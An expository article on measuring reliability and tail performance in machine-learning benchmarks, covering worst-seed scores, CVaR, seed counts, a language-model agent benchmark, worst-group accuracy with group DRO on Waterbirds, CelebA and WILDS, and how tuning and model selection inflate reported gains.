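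### Measures of spread and risk

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate scores for three kinds of unreliability: instability during a single training run, differences between training runs, and uneven performance across a trained program's attempts, called rollouts. For each kind, they measured the spread of typical results by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the risk of very bad results by CVaR.

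| Where results vary | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes between successive evaluations | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of the drops from the best score so far |
| Across training runs | Interquartile range of the runs' smoothed scores | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Across rollouts of a trained program | Interquartile range of the rollout scores | CVaR of the rollout scores |

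Scores vary even when a program improves steadily, so Chan and colleagues base their measures over time on the change in score from each evaluation to the next. They compute the interquartile range of these changes within a sliding window along the run. For short-term risk, they take the CVaR of the changes, which is the average of the sharpest drops.

Performance can also decline gradually. If successive evaluations give 10, 30, 50, 45, 40 and 35, no single drop exceeds 5 points, yet the program ends 15 points below its peak. The long-term measure detects this by taking the CVaR of the differences between each score and the highest one before it.

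Spread across runs is measured by smoothing each learning curve, so that jitter within a run doesn't count as a difference between runs, and comparing the runs at the same stage of training. Risk across runs is the average final score of the worst fraction α of runs. With n runs and an α of 1/n or less, only one run is included, so the measure equals the worst-seed score.

Scores are hard to combine across tasks because a score of 500 may be excellent in one game and poor in another. Chan and colleagues divide each measure by the algorithm's own range of performance, rank the algorithms within each task, and average the ranks. This makes different games comparable, but the ranks don't show whether an algorithm's worst runs were slightly worse than another's or useless.

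They tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs each. SAC and TD3 had the best median scores, which were similar, but SAC did better on every reliability measure during training. After training, both were among the less reliable algorithms. On 60 Atari video games, Rainbow had a significantly higher median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The Atari data had only five runs per game, so at any α up to 20% the CVaR across runs is calculated from only one run per game. Averaging over 60 games partly offsets the resulting noise.

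### The case for leaving out the tail

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games that allows two to three hours of play per game. They then drew smaller sets of runs from the 100 to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark used three or five runs and compared median scores across games, but they found that a reliable comparison of medians took 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, two samples from the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

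Some published comparisons were also unfair. The paper on the CURL algorithm used a scoring procedure that involved taking a maximum, and it rated CURL above an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

Since few laboratories can afford 100 runs, they proposed three tools that work with a handful:

- The interquartile mean pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarter, and averages the rest.
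- A performance profile is a curve that shows, for each possible score, the share of runs that exceeded it.
- A stratified bootstrap interval shows the uncertainty. The researcher redraws the runs of each task at random, with repeats allowed, recomputes the score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. It works well from about ten runs, but with three it comes out too narrow.

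The interquartile mean gains precision by leaving out the runs that a tail metric measures. Suppose algorithm A scores 1.0 in 80% of its runs and zero in the others, while algorithm B always scores 0.9. The interquartile mean is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. But B has the higher ordinary mean, 0.9 to 0.8, and the higher CVaR at α = 20%, 0.9 to zero. For normally distributed scores, however, the standard error of the interquartile mean is only about 1.1 times that of the mean, compared with 1.5 times for CVaR at α = 20%. The interquartile mean also prevents one extreme result from deciding a comparison. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game, which raised their averages.

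Their other tools do include the tail. The left end of a performance profile shows how many runs went badly, but the profiles of two algorithms often cross, and then they don't show which is better overall. They also suggested reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target such as human-level play. This is the same kind of quantity as the shortfall term in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, but with a fixed target instead of the edge of the tail. On a larger set of Atari games, the ranking by optimality gap differed from the rankings by median and interquartile mean. Recent algorithms had improved on average but seemed to do worse on games where they were still below human level.

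Which approach is better depends partly on whether the user can throw away a bad run. A company that trains a robot controller in simulation can train ten and keep the best, so the worst training seed wastes only computing time. It can't do this if the program must learn on a real robot or if each training run is too expensive to repeat. Nobody can choose which customers call or when a server fails, so a low worst-seed score is more serious when the seed controls the environment than when it controls training.

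### How many seeds a worst-seed score needs

The mean of more seeds is a better estimate of the same number. The worst of more seeds is an estimate of a different, lower number. For normally distributed scores, measured in standard deviations:

| Number of seeds | Expected worst score, below the mean | Typical error of the worst score | Standard error of the mean | Chance of missing a failure that strikes 5% of runs |
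|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 86% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 77% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 36% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.6% |

An algorithm that averages 80 points with a standard deviation of 5 has an expected worst score of about 74 with 5 seeds, 72 with 10 and 67 with 100. If two teams submitted it to a leaderboard of worst-seed scores, the team that ran more seeds would usually place lower. Going from 10 seeds to 100 also cuts the error of the worst score by only about a quarter, compared with more than two thirds for the mean.

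A leaderboard can make worst-seed scores fair by requiring the same number of seeds from everyone. If the requirement is five, for example, and a team has run more, the organizer can take the worst score in every possible group of five runs and average those scores. The average estimates the same quantity as the worst score from a single set of five runs, with less noise.

Neither remedy helps with rare failures. If an algorithm collapses in 5% of runs, a test with ten seeds will miss the collapse about 60% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse requires 59 seeds, or 299 if the algorithm collapses in 1% of runs. The number of seeds should therefore depend on how rare a failure the test is meant to detect.

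Large numbers of training runs used to take too much computing time to be practical. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games would take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They doubted that faster hardware would solve the problem, because harder benchmarks would need the extra computing power. Faster simulators have since made many runs practical for some tasks. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning that runs entirely on a graphics processor. Hundreds of training runs take two weeks on it and would take nearly a year on the most widely used older benchmark of this kind.

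Tomilin and colleagues used the speed to measure how much each additional seed improves the precision of the average score. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and computed 95% confidence intervals for the average score. The half-width of the interval averaged about 90% of the score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and shrank slowly after that. They used ten seeds for their main results, which gave a half-width of around 5% on the two easiest tasks and 30% on three of the harder ones.

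On the hardest tasks, the half-width of the interval for the average was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because occasional runs failed to learn anything useful. On two other tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. Someone who stopped at three would have thought the algorithm was more stable than it was. The worst-seed result depends even more than the average on whether the sample includes a failed run.

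### Eight language models on ComtradeBench

With language-model agents, the seed usually controls the test environment, because the model has already been trained. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (September 2026) reported worst-seed and other tail scores from tests of eight models on ComtradeBench, a benchmark that several of them had built earlier. The agent must request every page of trade records from a simulated data service, retry after temporary errors, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the clean records. The seed determines the data, so the correct answer is always known.

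In its original form the benchmark could not tell models apart. The scaffold, the software around the model, did the retrying and cleaning itself. When Zhang and colleagues ran seven models that way on one task, all seven submitted exactly the same data. The original scoring program checked only format and self-reported details, so invented records received the same 0.987 as correct ones. For the new test, they left all the decisions to the model and compared its records with the true ones. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: the submitted records that are correct, and the true records that the model found. Five tasks with ten seeds each gave 50 runs per model. (Some of the tail scores below are calculated from the published results for each seed.)

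| Model | Mean | Worst run | CVaR at α = 20% | Share of runs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0 | 0.720 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

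GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, have almost the same mean. Haiku has the better worst run and the better CVaR, but GPT-5 has more runs above 0.9. Most of this difference comes from the task that combines several kinds of error, on which Haiku scored 0.82 with every seed, while GPT-5 had six perfect runs, three at 0.81 and one zero. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 reverses the order, with all 50 of Haiku's runs passing and 49 of GPT-5's. A user who can check the results and repeat a failed run might prefer GPT-5, while one who can't might prefer Haiku.

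The evidence that Haiku is more reliable is weak, however. If GPT-5's single zero had been another 0.81, its CVaR would have been 0.801, slightly above Haiku's. One zero in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of 0.05% to 11%. A model that scores zero in 2% of its runs has a 36% chance of scoring no zeros in 50 runs, so Haiku could also score zero occasionally.

The worst run is also a poor basis for a ranking here, because five models tie at zero although their means range from 0 to 0.93. CVaR separates more of them, but it reflects differences between seeds less than it appears to. At α = 20%, the tail holds ten of the 50 runs, as many as one task contributes. For Haiku and Sonnet, those are the ten runs of a task in which the contents of the pages shift between requests, so their CVaR is their average on that task. Both models missed about a third of the records there, almost regardless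 of the seed.

A sixth task would have greatly changed the tail scores. It required the agent to submit 750 records at once, more than the output limit allowed, and the six models that attempted it averaged between 0 and 0.127. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it measured the limit instead of the models' decisions. That was sensible, but it shows how much a worst-case score depends on which tasks the organizer includes.

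On the task with duplicate records, GPT-4o had scored a perfect 1 with four seeds and zero with the other six. To investigate the zeros, they ran it 30 more times and kept full transcripts. Every run began with GPT-4o requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1. The service rejected the request with the same retry signal it sends for temporary faults. In 14 runs, GPT-4o tried page 1 after three or four rejections and then completed the task perfectly. In the other 16, which scored zero, it repeated the request four to nine times, gave up, and submitted an empty file with a note that it could not get the data.

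Duplicates therefore did not cause the zeros, which a clearer error message might have prevented. The zeros also did not depend on the seed in the usual sense, since the failed runs never received any of the seeded data. Seed 1 gave a zero in the main experiment and a success in the follow-up, even though the researchers had set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the zeros reflect an identifiable weakness in error recovery and not seed noise. They did find the cause, but whether GPT-4o escapes the loop in a given run still seems to depend on chance. For an agent like this, the worst-seed score is a worst-run score, and repeating the seed may not reproduce the failure.

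### How a worst-seed score can be gamed

There is little direct evidence of what teams would do to win on a worst-seed score. Zhang and colleagues compared seven other agent benchmarks and found none that reports a worst case over environment seeds. But the old habit of reporting only the best runs suggests that teams would do the same here, and this selection raises a minimum even more than an average. For the algorithm that averages 80 points, the worst score will be about 74 if a team runs five seeds and reports them all. If the team instead runs 20 seeds and presents the best five as its whole experiment, the worst reported score will be about 84, which is above the algorithm's true average.

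A team can also raise its reported worst score without hiding individual runs. Using three seeds instead of ten raises the expected worst score from 72 to 76. If the team repeats a five-seed experiment ten times, perhaps after small changes that have no real effect, and publishes the best set, the expected worst score rises from 74 to about 79. This need not be deliberate. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who select and report seeds can easily make many comparisons without realizing it, which makes a lucky result likely.

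Fixed, published seeds prevent a team from choosing convenient ones, but developers can tune on them as on any fixed test set. Agarwal and colleagues objected that fixed seeds may favor some algorithms and don't show how an algorithm would do with other seeds. Tuning can have large effects. Tomilin and colleagues changed one training setting and raised the reward of three algorithms on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader. That improvement was probably real, but a team that tries many settings on the same few seeds will also find some that suit only those seeds.

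An organizer can prevent both problems by drawing new seeds after teams submit their systems. For an agent benchmark with generated tasks, this only requires running the agent again. For a training algorithm, the organizer has to repeat the training, which is practical only with fast simulators. The organizer should give every system in a round the same new seeds, so that a difficult seed affects all of them, and should also rerun the earlier leaders on those seeds.

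New seeds do not help when a team has learned how the test generator works. Telling GPT-4o in its instructions that pages start at 1 would probably remove most of its zeros on every seed, without making it better at recovering from other errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that generated tasks make it harder to memorize particular items, but that models can still learn the generator or its templates.

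Luck also still affects the ranking. If 100 teams submit equally good algorithms and the organizer scores each by the worst of ten new seeds, the winner's score will be about 1.3 standard deviations too high. Ranking by the average of the same ten seeds would reduce this excess to 0.8. And if each algorithm collapses in 5% of its runs, about 60 of the 100 will finish the test without collapsing.

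## Worst-group accuracy becomes a benchmark score, 2019 to 2021

Worst-group accuracy measures failures that recur in every run because they affect one kind of example, whereas a worst-seed score measures failures that vary between runs. It became a standard score through research on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in most of the training data but have nothing to do with the task, such as a link between a type of bird and the scenery behind it. A model that relies on such a pattern can have high average accuracy and still fail on most of the examples that don't fit it.

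### Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds, in which a model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land, so that in the training images 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups.

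They also used CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity photographs, and trained models to recognize blond hair. In the training photographs 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, according to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group in both datasets:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
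|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly but get every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. The CelebA test set includes only 180 blond men, so a model could misclassify all of them and still be 99% accurate overall.

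Real networks partly matched these extremes. After standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the average was 94.8%, but the network recognized just 74 of the 180 blond men, or 41.1%. They found a similar gap in MultiNLI, a language test in which the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" are common in its contradictions, so a model can learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction. Average accuracy on MultiNLI was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

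Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds test set more balanced than the training data by putting half of each bird type on each background. With the training proportions, the test set would contain about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642, and at 90% accuracy the standard error for that group would be 3.7 points instead of 1.2. To keep the average accuracy comparable, they weighted the groups by their share of the training data. They could not balance CelebA in the same way, because its images are real photographs rather than composites.

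### Group distributionally robust optimization

To raise the lowest group score, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Ordinary training looks for the network parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all training examples. Group DRO looks for the parameters with the lowest loss on the worst group:

minimize over θ: max over g of E_g[loss(θ)]

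where E_g is the average over the training examples in group g. This also protects against any change in the mix of groups, because no mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst group. Unlike CVaR, which covers every subpopulation above a certain size, it covers only groups that a researcher has defined. It needs group labels during training but not when the model is in use.

The training program keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. It repeats three steps:

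1. It measures the loss L on examples from a group and multiplies that group's weight by exp(ηL), where η is a small step size.
2. It rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. It updates the network, scaling the influence of each example by the weight of its group.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 2 and 0.5, and η is 0.1. After one update of both groups, the first has 54% of the weight. If the losses stayed the same, it would have 82% after ten updates. In practice, its loss falls as training gives it more weight, and the weights settle. An earlier version of group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual version adds less than 5% to the training time. They proved that it converges when the loss is convex, but the loss of a neural network is not.

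With standard settings, group DRO did no better than ordinary training on CelebA. A large network can memorize its training data, and once its loss is close to zero in every group, there is no worst group left to favor. The failures appear only on new images. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularization, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit the training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. One was a penalty on large network weights, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size. The other was early stopping, after a single pass through the data instead of 50 or 300. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images:

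| Training settings | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training. A regularized network can't fit every training image, and ordinary training leaves the errors in the rare group because 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect an average over 4,795 images. Group DRO shifts those errors to the larger groups, and because the regularized network does not memorize the training images, good results on the rare group in training carry over to the test. Average accuracy usually fell by one to three points. On MultiNLI, early stopping raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%, but a stronger penalty did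 not help.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This gives small groups more weight than their training loss alone would. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

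Worst-group accuracy stayed fairly high even when the groups used in training were not exactly right. One CelebA experiment replaced sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant traits, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct labels.

A simpler alternative to group DRO is to draw training examples equally often from each group. After tuning both methods, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (91.4% vs. 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% vs. 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% vs. 64.8%). The evidence is strong only for MultiNLI, where the gap is more than six standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The CelebA gap is about 1.5 standard errors, since it comes from only ten photographs of blond men.

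### WILDS turns worst-group scores into shared targets

Waterbirds is artificial, and CelebA's hair-color task has little practical use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets from real applications in which the test data differ from the training data, for example because they come from another hospital. It specified the data splits, metric and default model for each dataset and opened a public leaderboard. The main ranking is for training methods that use the default models and no outside data, and other entries are ranked separately.

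Four of the ten datasets use a tail metric. The last three columns show results from the original experiments:

| Dataset and task | Groups compared | Score | Average, ordinary training | Tail score, ordinary training | Tail score, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | 16 groups: comments that mention one of eight identities, toxic or not | Lowest accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
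| FMoW: identify land use in satellite images | Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe, Oceania | Lowest accuracy | 53.0% | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| PovertyMap: estimate wealth from satellite images | Urban and rural areas | Lower correlation with survey data | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon: predict star ratings from reviews | 1,334 reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |

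A fifth dataset, Py150, measures code completion accuracy only on class and method names. This subpopulation matters to programmers, but it is fixed in advance and is not necessarily the one with the lowest accuracy.

Group DRO helped only on CivilComments, where Koh and colleagues got almost the same result, 69.2%, by showing the model toxic and harmless comments equally often. On FMoW they applied group DRO to years, though the score was based on regions, and on PovertyMap they applied it to countries, though the score was based on urban and rural areas. Its failure on these two datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well it would balance the scored groups.

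Accuracy on FMoW was lowest in Africa, at 32.3%, and above 55% in every other region. The training images were from before 2013, and the test images were from 2016 or later. On new locations photographed before 2013, accuracy in Africa was 69.1%, higher than in Europe or the Americas, so a developer who checked the regions only on older images would have missed the problem. A shortage of training images does not fully explain the drop in Africa, because Oceania also had few and did not show the same drop.

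### How WILDS scores CivilComments

CivilComments consists of reader comments on news articles. Models trained on such data tend to treat the mere mention of some identities as a sign of toxicity. A Kaggle competition had scored models on the data with a weighted combination of several measures. After talking to the dataset's creators, Koh and colleagues replaced that score with worst-group accuracy, mainly for simplicity. They also noted that one component of the old score could mislead because it assumed that a moderator can set a different threshold for each identity.

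The eight identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues split the comments about each identity into toxic and harmless ones. Without this split, a model could be equally accurate on two identities while flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. The score gives both kinds of error the same weight, although a website's moderators may care much more about one.

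To make the group scores more precise, Koh and colleagues also tripled the test set to 133,782 comments and merged small categories. "Other religions", for example, includes Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist. They left out psychiatric or mental illness, an identity in the Kaggle competition, because it had too few comments for a reliable estimate. Accuracy on it seemed higher than on the other groups, so they thought it unlikely to affect the worst-group score. The smallest remaining group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 test comments.

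Worst-group accuracy covers only groups large enough to measure. Most pairs of identities were mentioned together in too few comments to score, though a comment that mentions two identities may be harder to classify than one that mentions either alone.

A low group score can also reflect poor data. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict which people suspected of carrying a weapon actually had one. Models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training a model specifically on the worst-scoring groups did not reduce the gap. The researchers suggested that biased policing had made the data noisier for some groups, and they left the dataset out of WILDS. On a leaderboard, a group with noisy data could keep the worst-group score low however good the training method was.

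### Group sizes and the bias of the worst group

For the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval is almost 9 points wide. Developers also choose training settings using worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, where the smallest group has 133 images in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues warned that this tuning would be even noisier if the Waterbirds validation set were as unbalanced as the training data.

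The downward bias of the lowest score grows as the organizer divides the data into more groups. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on every group and the test set has 1,600 examples. With eight groups of 200, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87%. With 16 groups of 100, it will average about 84%. A benchmark that adds groups will therefore show lower scores even if the models have not changed.

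This bias is negligible in FMoW, because Africa trails the other regions by more than 20 points. It grows as training brings the groups' accuracies closer together. After group DRO training on CivilComments, seven of the 16 groups had average accuracies between 69% and 74%, close enough for chance to affect which came last. When a method lifts the worst group toward the others, the measured gain is therefore smaller than the real one.

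Amazon has too many groups for a minimum to be useful. Individual reviewers' accuracies ranged from 12% to 100%, and each reviewer has only 75 test reviews. The 10th percentile is more stable than the minimum but still noisy. Koh and colleagues calculated that if all reviewers had the same true accuracy of 71.9%, the reviewer at the 10th percentile would score 65.4% by chance, compared with the actual 53.8%. Chance alone would therefore produce more than a third of the 18-point gap between the average and the tail score. With 75 reviews per person, the score from a single run moves in steps of 1.3 points. The published results for ordinary training and group DRO, 53.8% and 53.3%, could differ by only one correct review in one of three runs.

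Another remedy is to average accuracy over several of the worst groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for choosing training settings and called it Top-M worst-group accuracy. Its 12 image collections each have 20 classes, with the images redrawn in 20 visual styles, such as different kinds of painting. Every pair of class and style is a group, so each collection has 400 groups, compared with four in Waterbirds. The lowest accuracy among so many groups is mostly noise. If every group had 50 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 76%.

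In experiments on eight of the collections, Mussard and colleagues found that a greater variety of groups changed the ranking of the training methods, although simple balancing remained competitive. They report that when there were many groups, tuning on Top-M accuracy led to better final worst-group accuracy than tuning on the single worst group. A rough calculation for the eight equally good groups of 200 supports this. The average of the lowest three would be about 88%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with 87% and 1.3 points for the lowest alone. However, averaging three groups makes a severe failure in one count for only a third as much.

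### Differences between training runs

The instability comes partly from noise in small groups and partly from differences between the trained models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) separates the two. If errors on different test examples are independent across training runs, the variance of test accuracy is the sum of p(1 − p) over all n examples, divided by n², where p is the share of runs that get a given example wrong. Any variance beyond that comes from real differences in quality between runs.

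Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet with identical settings and different seeds. The standard deviation of the runs' true accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary test images and 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, the new test set that Recht and colleagues built to match the original. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.26 points on three test sets with deliberately different images, such as sketches. The variance on each of these three sets was at least six times that on ImageNet-V2 and more than 25 times that on the ordinary images.

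These differences in average accuracy over a whole test set are small in absolute terms, but they affect how to interpret a run that scores above average. On ordinary images, the higher score mostly reflects luck with the particular test items. On sketches, the run may really be better, but probably only on similar images, since runs that did well on sketches had no detectable advantage on ObjectNet, another of the shifted sets.

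Results on WILDS vary much more between runs, but they follow Jordan's pattern only loosely. On CivilComments, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 for worst-group accuracy. Koh and colleagues attribute the larger figure to the small size of the groups and ask for five runs on this dataset instead of the usual three. More runs reduce the effect of the seed but not the error from having only 520 comments in the smallest group. Excluding CivilComments and Amazon, the typical standard deviation was 2.6 points on shifted test data and 2.0 on unshifted data, which they consider comparable. They suggest that training on data from several sources may have helped.

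Results varied most on Camelyon17, where models look for tumors in images of tissue. Models train on images from three hospitals, with a fourth for validation and a fifth for testing, and are scored by average accuracy. Ordinary training reached 70.3% on the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs. Some runs did well there, but Koh and colleagues could not reliably identify those runs from results on the other hospitals.

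Koh and colleagues require ten runs for Camelyon17 entries, which lowers the standard error of the mean from 3.7 points with three runs to 2.0. Ten runs are still not enough to separate ordinary training from group DRO, which averaged 68.4%. More runs also don't show how a model would do at a sixth hospital, and they warn developers against fitting their methods to the single test hospital. PovertyMap is smaller, so they could vary the test data too. They divide its 23 countries in five different ways, train once on each division and average the scores, so the reported spread includes differences between countries as well as between runs.

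## What competition on worst-group accuracy produced, 2020 to 2026

Researchers compared worst-group accuracy on the shared benchmarks Waterbirds, CelebA and WILDS, and many new training methods soon raised it. Later comparisons found that much of the improvement came from how researchers tuned and selected their models. The remaining gains appeared only on some kinds of data.

### Tuned baselines

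The first warning came from domain generalization, a neighboring field in which a model trains on data from several sources, such as photographs and cartoons, and is tested on a source it has never seen. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods, including group DRO, on seven image collections. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method, then repeated the entire study three times, including the search for settings, so that the comparison would not depend on one lucky search. They measured average accuracy on the unseen source, not worst-group accuracy.

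| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sources | 67.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Each training source, left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Held-out images from the test source | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Their ordinary training also beat the best earlier results on four of the collections, by 0.8 to 2 points. They credited a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and acknowledged that the other methods might benefit from the same improvements. Their study shows that earlier papers used weak baselines, but not that specialized methods are useless.

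The images used to choose settings could also determine whether one method outscored another. One of the collections, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits with misleading colors. A method called invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% on it and ordinary training 58.5% when settings were chosen on images from the test source, but both scored about 52% when settings were chosen on images from the training sources.

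Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues reached a similar result for worst-group accuracy itself in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method and ran each five times. Two of their baselines balance the groups, either by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest or by drawing from each group equally often. Just Train Twice, a method that needs no group labels in training, trains a model briefly, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong.

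| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Balancing by discarding | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Balancing by sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The three methods that use group labels in training differed statistically significantly only on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data averaged 82.2% worst-group accuracy and group DRO averaged 81.3%. Discarding data leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, and it ran about seven times as fast as group DRO across the datasets. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that either the tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the data that discarding removes.

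They suggest that MultiNLI is different because its misleading pattern is weak. Negation words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and balancing hurts more than it helps.

### Selection by worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training did far better in this comparison than in the original experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, where it scored 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Much of the difference probably comes from model selection. Researchers train a network with many settings, measure it on a validation set after each pass through the data, and report the test score of the best version. Idrissi and colleagues chose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation images even if the training method uses none.

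Selecting by average accuracy instead lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 15.6 points, averaged over the four datasets. Group DRO lost 14.9 points and Just Train Twice lost 19.7. The selection rule therefore mattered about twice as much as the choice between ordinary training and group DRO, which differed by 7 points. A paper can report a large gain from selection alone if its own method is tuned on worst-group accuracy and its baseline on average accuracy.

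Group labels may not be needed to decide when to stop training. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tested stopping rules on six of the datasets. Stopping when average accuracy was highest left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below what the best possible stopping point would have given. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class was highest left it only 1.8 points below. This second rule needs only class labels, such as blond or not blond, which every labeled dataset already includes.

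Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy can be very noisy, because a few images may decide the choice. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men. Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings that all have a true accuracy of 85% on this group, and that the group is always the worst. The standard error is 2.6 points, so with independent noise the best setting will score about 91% on validation. Its expected accuracy on new images is still 85%. A separate test set removes this inflation from the reported score, but the researcher has in effect picked a setting at random.

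In practice, settings differ in true accuracy. If the standard deviation of that accuracy is 2 points, the selected setting will score about 7.5 points above the average setting on validation, but its true accuracy will be only 2.7 points above average.

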